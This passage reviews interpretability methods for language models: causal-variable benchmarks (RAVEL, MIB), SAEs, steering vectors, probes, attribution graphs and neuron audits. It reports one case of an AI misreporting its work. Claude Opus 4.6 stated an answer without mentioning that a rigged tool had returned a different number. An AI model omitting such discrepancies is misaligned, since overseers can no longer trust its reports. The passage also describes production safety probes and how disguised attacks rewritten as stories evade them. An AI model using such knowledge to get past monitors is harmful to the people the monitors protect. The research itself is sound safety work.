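Many concepts share an activation with others. A model that reads "Paris" may recall a country, a continent and a language together, and replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Tokyo would change all three. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for methods that try to separate such concepts. Suppose a method identifies features for the country. In the cause test, replacing those features with Tokyo's should make the model answer "Japan" when asked for the country of Paris. In the isolation test, the model should still answer "Europe" when asked for the continent after the same replacement.

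*RAVEL* compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. Multi-task DAS, which is trained on both tests at once, gave the best results, and multi-task training also improved masking. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still does worse than DAS on all three attributes in both models tested, although it beats the other published methods in five of the six cases.

Researchers also use RAVEL to test SAEs, usually by averaging the cause and isolation scores. *C²R* (2026) modified SAE training to reduce two common faults, in which a concept is spread over several features or is missing from the feature that should represent it. Both faults became less frequent, but the RAVEL score hardly changed, so reducing them does not necessarily make an SAE better at controlling a given attribute.

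### Named variables in MIB

MIB, the benchmark behind many of the circuit comparisons above, has a separate track for named variables. These include RAVEL's country, continent and language attributes, and the carry in two-digit addition. For multiple-choice questions, MIB's algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose one question labels its choices A to D, and another labels them K to N and has L as its right answer. Swapping the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, while swapping in the letter should make it answer L.

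The scores are interchange intervention accuracies, the percentages of pairs on which the patched model and the algorithm agree. Arad and colleagues list these as the baselines for their shared task. Each cell gives the average across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
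| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
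| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except the first. The averages include layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, so a method's score at its best layer is a fairer test of whether it can find the variable. A high average is more useful to someone who doesn't know which layer to examine.

At the best layer, plain neurons match DAS on the answer letter in Llama-3.1 and slightly beat it in Gemma-2. These results are weak evidence for comparing the methods, because replacing the whole activation scores 100 in both cases. The model has probably already computed the letter by that layer, so a method doesn't need to separate it from other information.

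For the carry in Gemma-2, neurons, principal components and SAE features all score 43 or 44 at their best layers, but DAS scores only 35. DAS could in principle have matched neurons and principal components, so its search probably went wrong. No method scores above 44, though, so Gemma-2 may not use a carry at all. The benchmark can't show whether a variable is absent or every method missed it.

Published DAS scores can also be hard to reproduce. On the indirect object identification task, MIB measures squared error in the logits, so lower scores are better. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* repeated the DAS tests in GPT-2 Small and came close to the official score for the variable that stores a name's position (2.27 against 2.20), but not for the one that stores the name itself (2.93 against 2.08). In that paper's accuracy test of the one variable that changes the answer, DAS scored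 79.0%, swapping the whole vector 77.2%, and swapping a random subspace 40.5%. Reporting only the 79.0% would overstate the contribution of the learned directions, which scored just 1.8 points higher than swapping the whole vector.

### Gains from non-linear featurizers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the features that DAS, principal components and SAEs produce as linear, because the value of each feature comes from projecting the activation onto a line. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team to enter the variable track of the 2025 shared task, added non-linear steps to DAS. One version passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes large values towards −1 or 1. The other adds a small neural network during training. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in brackets and a dash where the team submitted no result.

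| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The improvements are large on RAVEL but small on multiple-choice questions, and results for the carry didn't improve. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, so the RAVEL gains come from a single model.

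Arad and colleagues warn that the featurizer may be learning the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen when the map is unrestricted. When they repeated Geiger and colleagues' equality experiment with more flexible maps, the first layer no longer fitted the algorithm better than the later ones. The user would still get a high score but would not learn where the variable is.

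The shared-task results don't look like an extreme case of this. The simpler version does as well on RAVEL as the one with the network, and a map that could fit anything should have improved the carry results too. Scores also still vary by layer. On RAVEL, the tanh version's best layer is 5 to 9 points above its average, compared with 6 to 8 points for DAS. These patterns are reassuring, but they can't replace a direct control, such as running the same featurizers on a model with random weights.

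It is also unclear how often non-linear maps are necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such variables in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for non-linear concepts in neural networks. Until someone finds a clear case in a large model, it makes sense to start with a linear map and require extra controls before accepting a non-linear one.

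### When part of an activation beats the whole

Linear DAS can also give exaggerated results. When the expected answer is the one the model gives to the source prompt, it would be strange for replacing a small part of the activation to work better than replacing all of it, because a full replacement transfers everything the source activation contains.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that DAS is often more accurate than whole-activation patching. At 16,489 places inside networks, DAS had an effect significantly above the paper's reference value. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-activation patching at 8,800 of these places, where its median accuracy was 0.33 compared with 0.16 for patching. It was significantly less accurate at only 30. The training objective seems partly responsible. At the networks' readout, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a median accuracy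 of 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the model, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 when trained with a squared-error loss and 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-activation patching.

This casts some doubt on MIB's answer-letter results, where the expected answer is the source's letter. In Llama-3.1, DAS averages 94, while replacing the whole activation averages 77. DAS may score higher because it finds directions that push the output harder than the model's own signal does. This objection doesn't apply to RAVEL's isolation test or to the answer position, where replacing the whole activation changes things that should stay the same.

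### The price of a hypothesis

DAS needs labelled pairs, a causal model, gradients and permission to overwrite activations. The number of pairs varies greatly. MIB supplies 100,000 training examples for RAVEL but only 110 for its simple multiple-choice questions, and DAS still did well on those. The causal model is often harder to provide, because DAS can only test the variable that the user thought of. A failed test for toxicity doesn't rule out that the model represents toxicity, since the user may have picked the wrong layer or too few dimensions.

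An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations in general, without a hypothesis, so its features are available before anyone has a question. DAS instead learns new directions for every variable. MIB therefore arguably tests SAEs on a task they weren't built for, and their losing to DAS in this test doesn't show that they are bad at suggesting concepts nobody had considered.

SAE features have a lower average than neurons in all eight rows of the MIB table. This gap is harder to explain away because neurons, like SAE features, existed before the question was posed, and the same kind of mask selects both. For these variables, training an SAE brought no advantage over using the model's neurons.

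Other unsupervised features can fit the variables better. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few local directions. An activation x in region k is approximately

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are the local directions, and z says how far to move along each. They trained this model without labels and then used a mask to select centres and directions for each variable. The table compares the results with those of other methods.

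| Variable and model | SAE features | Regions | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

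Regions beat SAE features on every variable tested and narrowly beat DAS on the continent variable. In Gemma-2, using only the regions' centres left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged, so which region an activation falls in is enough to identify a city's attributes. The same restriction cut the answer-position score from 80 to 39, because that variable depends on differences within a region.

The comparison gives the regions two advantages. Shafran and colleagues trained them on MIB's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose dictionaries. The team also scored the regions on MIB's validation examples but copied the other methods' scores from the original benchmark. If all the methods were tested on the same data, the regions' narrow wins over DAS could easily disappear, but their 14-point lead over SAE features on Gemma-2's continent variable probably wouldn't.

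## Detecting or changing a behaviour

A developer who wants to flag toxic requests, or to stop a model refusing harmless ones, can judge an interpretability method by whether it works, even if it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. But prompting and fine-tuning can often achieve the same result without interpretability, so the method also has to work better than they do or offer some other advantage.

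### Difference-in-means vectors

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. The user collects activations h at one layer, on texts that express a concept and on texts that don't, and computes

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

The dot product h·w scores how strongly a new text expresses the concept. Adding αw to the activations during a run steers the model towards the concept, with α setting the strength. The "refusal direction" mentioned earlier is one such vector.

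A trained linear probe also supplies a vector, and each SAE feature supplies two. The encoder vector computes the feature's value from an activation, so it serves as a detector. The SAE adds the decoder vector, scaled by that value, when it reconstructs the activation, so the decoder vector serves as a steering direction.

A vector that detects a concept well can steer badly. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated information that varies around zero. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its vector is (1, −1). The concept changes only the first number, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises s by 1 without changing n. Adding the probe's vector raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1, which corrupts the unrelated information. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen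 and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar reason for preferring an SAE's decoder to its encoder as the representation of a concept.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B, taken from published lists of SAE feature labels. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them written by another language model to include the concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

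For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Five instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

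| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, average | Steering, 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature, chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
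| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering. As in the example above, linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

SAE features detected concepts much better when the researchers chose them using labelled examples instead of the features' own labels, so bad feature labels explain much of the SAEs' poor result. Better detection did not improve steering, though. The detection scores are also weak evidence about the value of activations, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

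Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but a user choosing a method can accept it. The result also seems solid because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) wrote new steering prompts for the 9B model and scored 1.079.

The benchmark covers a narrow kind of control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the benchmark's concepts are often fine-grained and that its instructions were not designed to test them. A typical trial tests whether the model can work a specific topic into an answer about something else. The ranking might not hold for a different kind of change, such as making a model refuse less often.

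### Choosing SAE features that steer

Some researchers think AxBench used the wrong SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to patterns in the input from features that promote particular words in the output. Few features do both. For example, one Gemma-2 feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it didn't make the model write about that concept. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if continuing "primary school".

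One way to find output features starts with the logit lens, which lists the tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes. The feature is then amplified on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the output score measures how probable the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. Computing the score takes one forward pass per feature. The table shows how filtering features by output score changed steering scores on Gemma-2 9B.

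| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in the original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the original AxBench results. Their own SAE scores were already higher than those results before any filtering, and at layer 31 most of the gain came from other differences in their setup. Filtering also drops concepts whose features score badly, whereas the other methods had to steer towards all of them. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that it has been dropped.

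Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAE features came close to AxBench's LoRA score, but that score was measured on AxBench's own concepts, so the two aren't directly comparable. Prompting still did better than the SAE features on the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and consider it less useful in production than in research, where successful steering can confirm that a feature's label is right.

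### Copying what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, investigated why prompts steer better than vectors. They had a model answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt and took the difference between the two sets of activations. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant steering vector shifts the activations equally at every token, so it doesn't reproduce the prompt's effect.

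Their replacement learns how hard to push at each token. It changes an activation a to

a + α · max(0, a·u + b) · z,

where z is the steering direction, and u and b form a small probe that sets the strength from the activation itself. Training adjusts all three until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. It can use only the answers in which the prompt worked, which gives the method a chance to outperform the prompt. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards personas.

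That would close the gap in the AxBench table, but only for a user who already has a prompt that works reasonably often. The formula also assumes that the prompt's effect lies along one direction, which isn't true of every instruction. When the assumption fails, training the vector to make the desired answers more probable can give better control than training it to imitate the prompt's activations, although the vector then copies the prompt's mechanism less faithfully.

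### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEs could plausibly improve detection. If a few SAE features represent the right concepts, a probe trained on only those features should need fewer examples and be more robust than one trained on the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2 9B. Its SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

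In one study, researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when training sets had as few as two examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data.

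Choosing a probe by validation score makes no sense when the validation data are unreliable, so the tests of label noise and distribution shift compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average with up to half of the labels flipped, and it often generalised worse to changed inputs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it hardly responded to the French phrase.

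An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too weak. When their own SAE probes read only the last token, they beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6% of the 60 tasks they tried, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to read.

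### Google DeepMind's results and its change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety problem. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Around 20 features together could, but they transferred less well to the new data. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

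The SAE also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt by the SAE had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the new data than a probe trained on the original activations. This still doesn't show why the SAE features failed. Harmful intent may be a judgement that depends on many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it. The baseline was also nearly perfect, so SAEs could hardly have improved on it.

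Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research because other teams had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, while the clear successes mostly came from niche tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding tasks on which they beat simple methods should not be so hard.

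The team did not abandon SAEs, which had been useful in this project. An SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, revealing that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before training, so the ordinary probes that beat the SAEs had benefited from SAE-based cleaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience when a feature that responded to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. About a quarter of the dataset's labels differed from those given by a panel of language models. On these disputed examples, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The researchers could also find the bad labels by checking where logistic regression's predictions differed from the dataset's labels. The practical advantage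 of SAEs here is that someone has already trained and labelled the features, so a user can read through them quickly.

### Probes in production

Developers now use probes to monitor their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google deployed. The table gives error rates on test sets. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote as stories.

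| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens only | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
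| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The simple probes fail on long inputs because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 tokens in a prompt score −1, the average is still almost −1. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it has the same problem at this length. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens catches every long attack, but in a prompt this long, some harmless token is likely to score highly by chance. The rolling-window probe averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so a single stray token matters less.

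Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the windowed probe would flag about 91 of them, along with about 7,000 harmless requests. It therefore makes sense to have a slower text classifier check the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error rate by sending about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

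Anthropic uses a similar design to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this design on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads activations at every token as the model writes. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model, and the final score combined the probe's and the classifier's scores in nearly equal parts. The table compares this design with Anthropic's earlier ones and gives compute relative to the oldest.

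| System | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. A linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

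In the system with two text classifiers, the smaller one used about 77% of the compute, and roughly 10% of traffic reached the larger one. Removing the smaller classifier's compute and sending only 5.5% of traffic to the larger one would reduce the compute figure from 27.8 to about 3.5, which matches the table. The earlier drop from 150 owes a lot to more efficient models, not just to the two-stage design.

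The probe also improves accuracy. Combining it with a text classifier blocked more attacks than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Neither company has solved the problem of determined attackers. The windowed Gemini probe missed over 40% of the disguised attacks, and even Flash missed a fifth.

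### Predicting which features will steer

A feature that activates on the right prompts may still have no effect on the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes that Anthropic published in May. Two features respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. Suppressing one changes a Claude model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other does nothing.

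The two features influence different later features. The ineffective one feeds into features for writing colour codes, while the effective one feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the prompt asks for the hex code of green instead, suppressing the supposedly ineffective feature changes the answer to the code for blue. A failed steering test on one prompt therefore does not prove that a feature does nothing.

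To test whether this helps in general, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
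| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream features helped, but ten groups are a small sample and the best score is still far from 0. For now, a user can save time by ranking candidates this way but still has to test each promising one by steering with it.

### How a steering success can mislead

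A large steering vector can push activations far outside their normal range. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whichever method was used. Arad and colleagues found a feature that produced fluent sentences about hair at a moderate strength and endless repetition of "hair" at a high one. Less obvious damage is more likely to mislead. A model might stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer processes their content properly, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the steering had switched off refusal.

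It helps to measure the dot product of the activations with the unit-length steering direction on ordinary prompts. If that number normally lies between −2 and 4 and steering pushes it to 30, the experiment shows how the model behaves in a state it probably never enters without steering. An effect that appears within the normal range and grows steadily with steering strength is better evidence.

Even moderate steering may produce a behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses. A vector that directly raises the logit of "Sorry" near the last layer can make a model refuse everything, although its ordinary refusals may start with detecting harm many layers earlier. Steering is weaker evidence than the single-direction patches discussed earlier. Those patches take their values from a real input, whereas users choose a steering vector's strength freely, often by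 searching for the one that works best.

When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used random vectors of the same length as a control. This control can rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it can't show that the model uses the chosen direction. Testing that requires removing the direction on prompts where the behaviour occurs naturally. If adding the direction causes refusals but removing it leaves ordinary refusals unchanged, either the model refuses through another mechanism or a backup mechanism has compensated for the removal.

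## Searching without a hypothesis

Probes, DAS and steering vectors all need a concept to start from, and sometimes the user has none. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, and it wasn't obvious which concept to probe for. Several tools can generate candidate concepts, but each is limited to concepts of a particular form and may miss others.

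| Tool | Form it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | A direction that is active on few inputs | Concepts that are active most of the time or have a non-linear representation |
| Neurons | The strong activations of one hidden unit | Concepts spread thinly over many units |
| Vocabulary readouts | A word, usually a single token | Concepts without a one-token name |
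| Activation-to-text decoders | A thought that a few paragraphs can describe | Information that the decoder can't put into words |

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features

An SAE turns an activation x into feature values fᵢ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The eᵢ are encoder vectors, the dᵢ are decoder vectors of length one, and the numbers bᵢ and the vector c are learned offsets. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. In the classic version, training minimises

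‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Raising λ leaves fewer features to read on each input but makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty also shrinks the feature values. Suppose an activation is 3 times one decoder vector. The loss is then (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE gives f = 2.5, and it would give f = 0 for a concept with a true strength below 0.5. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest features, although some activations may need more features than others.

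The sparsity penalty can change what a feature means. Suppose the word "elephant" activates two directions at right angles, one for elephants and one for words that start with E, each with strength 1. Two separate features would add 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn an elephant feature that includes the initial letter, and its "starts with E" feature doesn't activate on "elephant". Someone using the "starts with E" feature as a detector could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter.

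A transcoder learns features in a similar way, but it approximates the computation of an MLP block instead of reconstructing an activation. It takes the block's input x and is trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where T(x) is the transcoder's output. Its features therefore show which inputs lead the block to which outputs.

### SAEBench and the unexplained error

Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to measure, so developers long used them to compare SAEs. The benchmark SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and how useful they are for removing knowledge from a model. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably do better on the practical measures.

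Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. They were slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger parts. The small part has too few features to include one for the word "elephant", so its "starts with E" feature has to activate on that word too.

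No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Researchers can measure how much the error matters by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 with a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. The SAE may miss important concepts, so not finding a concept in its features is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

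SAEs can also find features that the model never learned. They produce plausible features even for transformers with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar problem, a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. SAEs may find plausible features in random networks because text already consists of sparse, recognisable pieces, such as the word "Tuesday", and a random network preserves them. Common summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned in training.

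Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. To identify them, a user can train a second SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model and look for features in the first SAE that have no counterpart in the second. *The Dead Salmons* recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability in general, with each finding tested against an explicit alternative explanation.

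### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to another. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, add these connections for a single prompt:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
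2. Replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder. In Anthropic's tests, this replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original about half the time.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values from that run, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes".
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. With attention and rescaling frozen, these contributions are linear, so they can simply be added up.
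5. Remove the weak connections and group similar features until a person can read the graph.

After the third step, the error nodes guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The replacement model's features may produce that output through a different mechanism from the original model's, so the researchers also have to change features in the original model and check the effects.

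*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used an attribution graph to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. The model was given an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph contained an "ends in 91" feature that was active before the tool ran and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer itself and relied on that. The basic attribution-graph method can't explain why the model's attention heads favoured the earlier answer, because it takes the attention weights as given.

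The Anthropic researchers who developed the method said it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own graphs, and the examples they published are successes.

### Whether ordinary neurons are already legible

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. In one small language model, for example, a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this kind of evidence.

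The best-known tangled neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in that model's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

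For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activations. About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons had offshoots, which Cammarata counts as part of the main job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

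That example is convincing because Cammarata could watch the neuron change during training. Without such a history, it is easy to invent a link between two things after the fact, and the 90% figure depends on which links count. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

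Predictions are a better test than labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. Random text makes this test easier than AxBench's detection test, which included related words used in the wrong sense. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired.

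The model Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks (the experts). They also set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that the model relies mostly on its neurons' strong activations, although they accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

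inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this result comes from a single model and leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share that Tigges and colleagues kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The post then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
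|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

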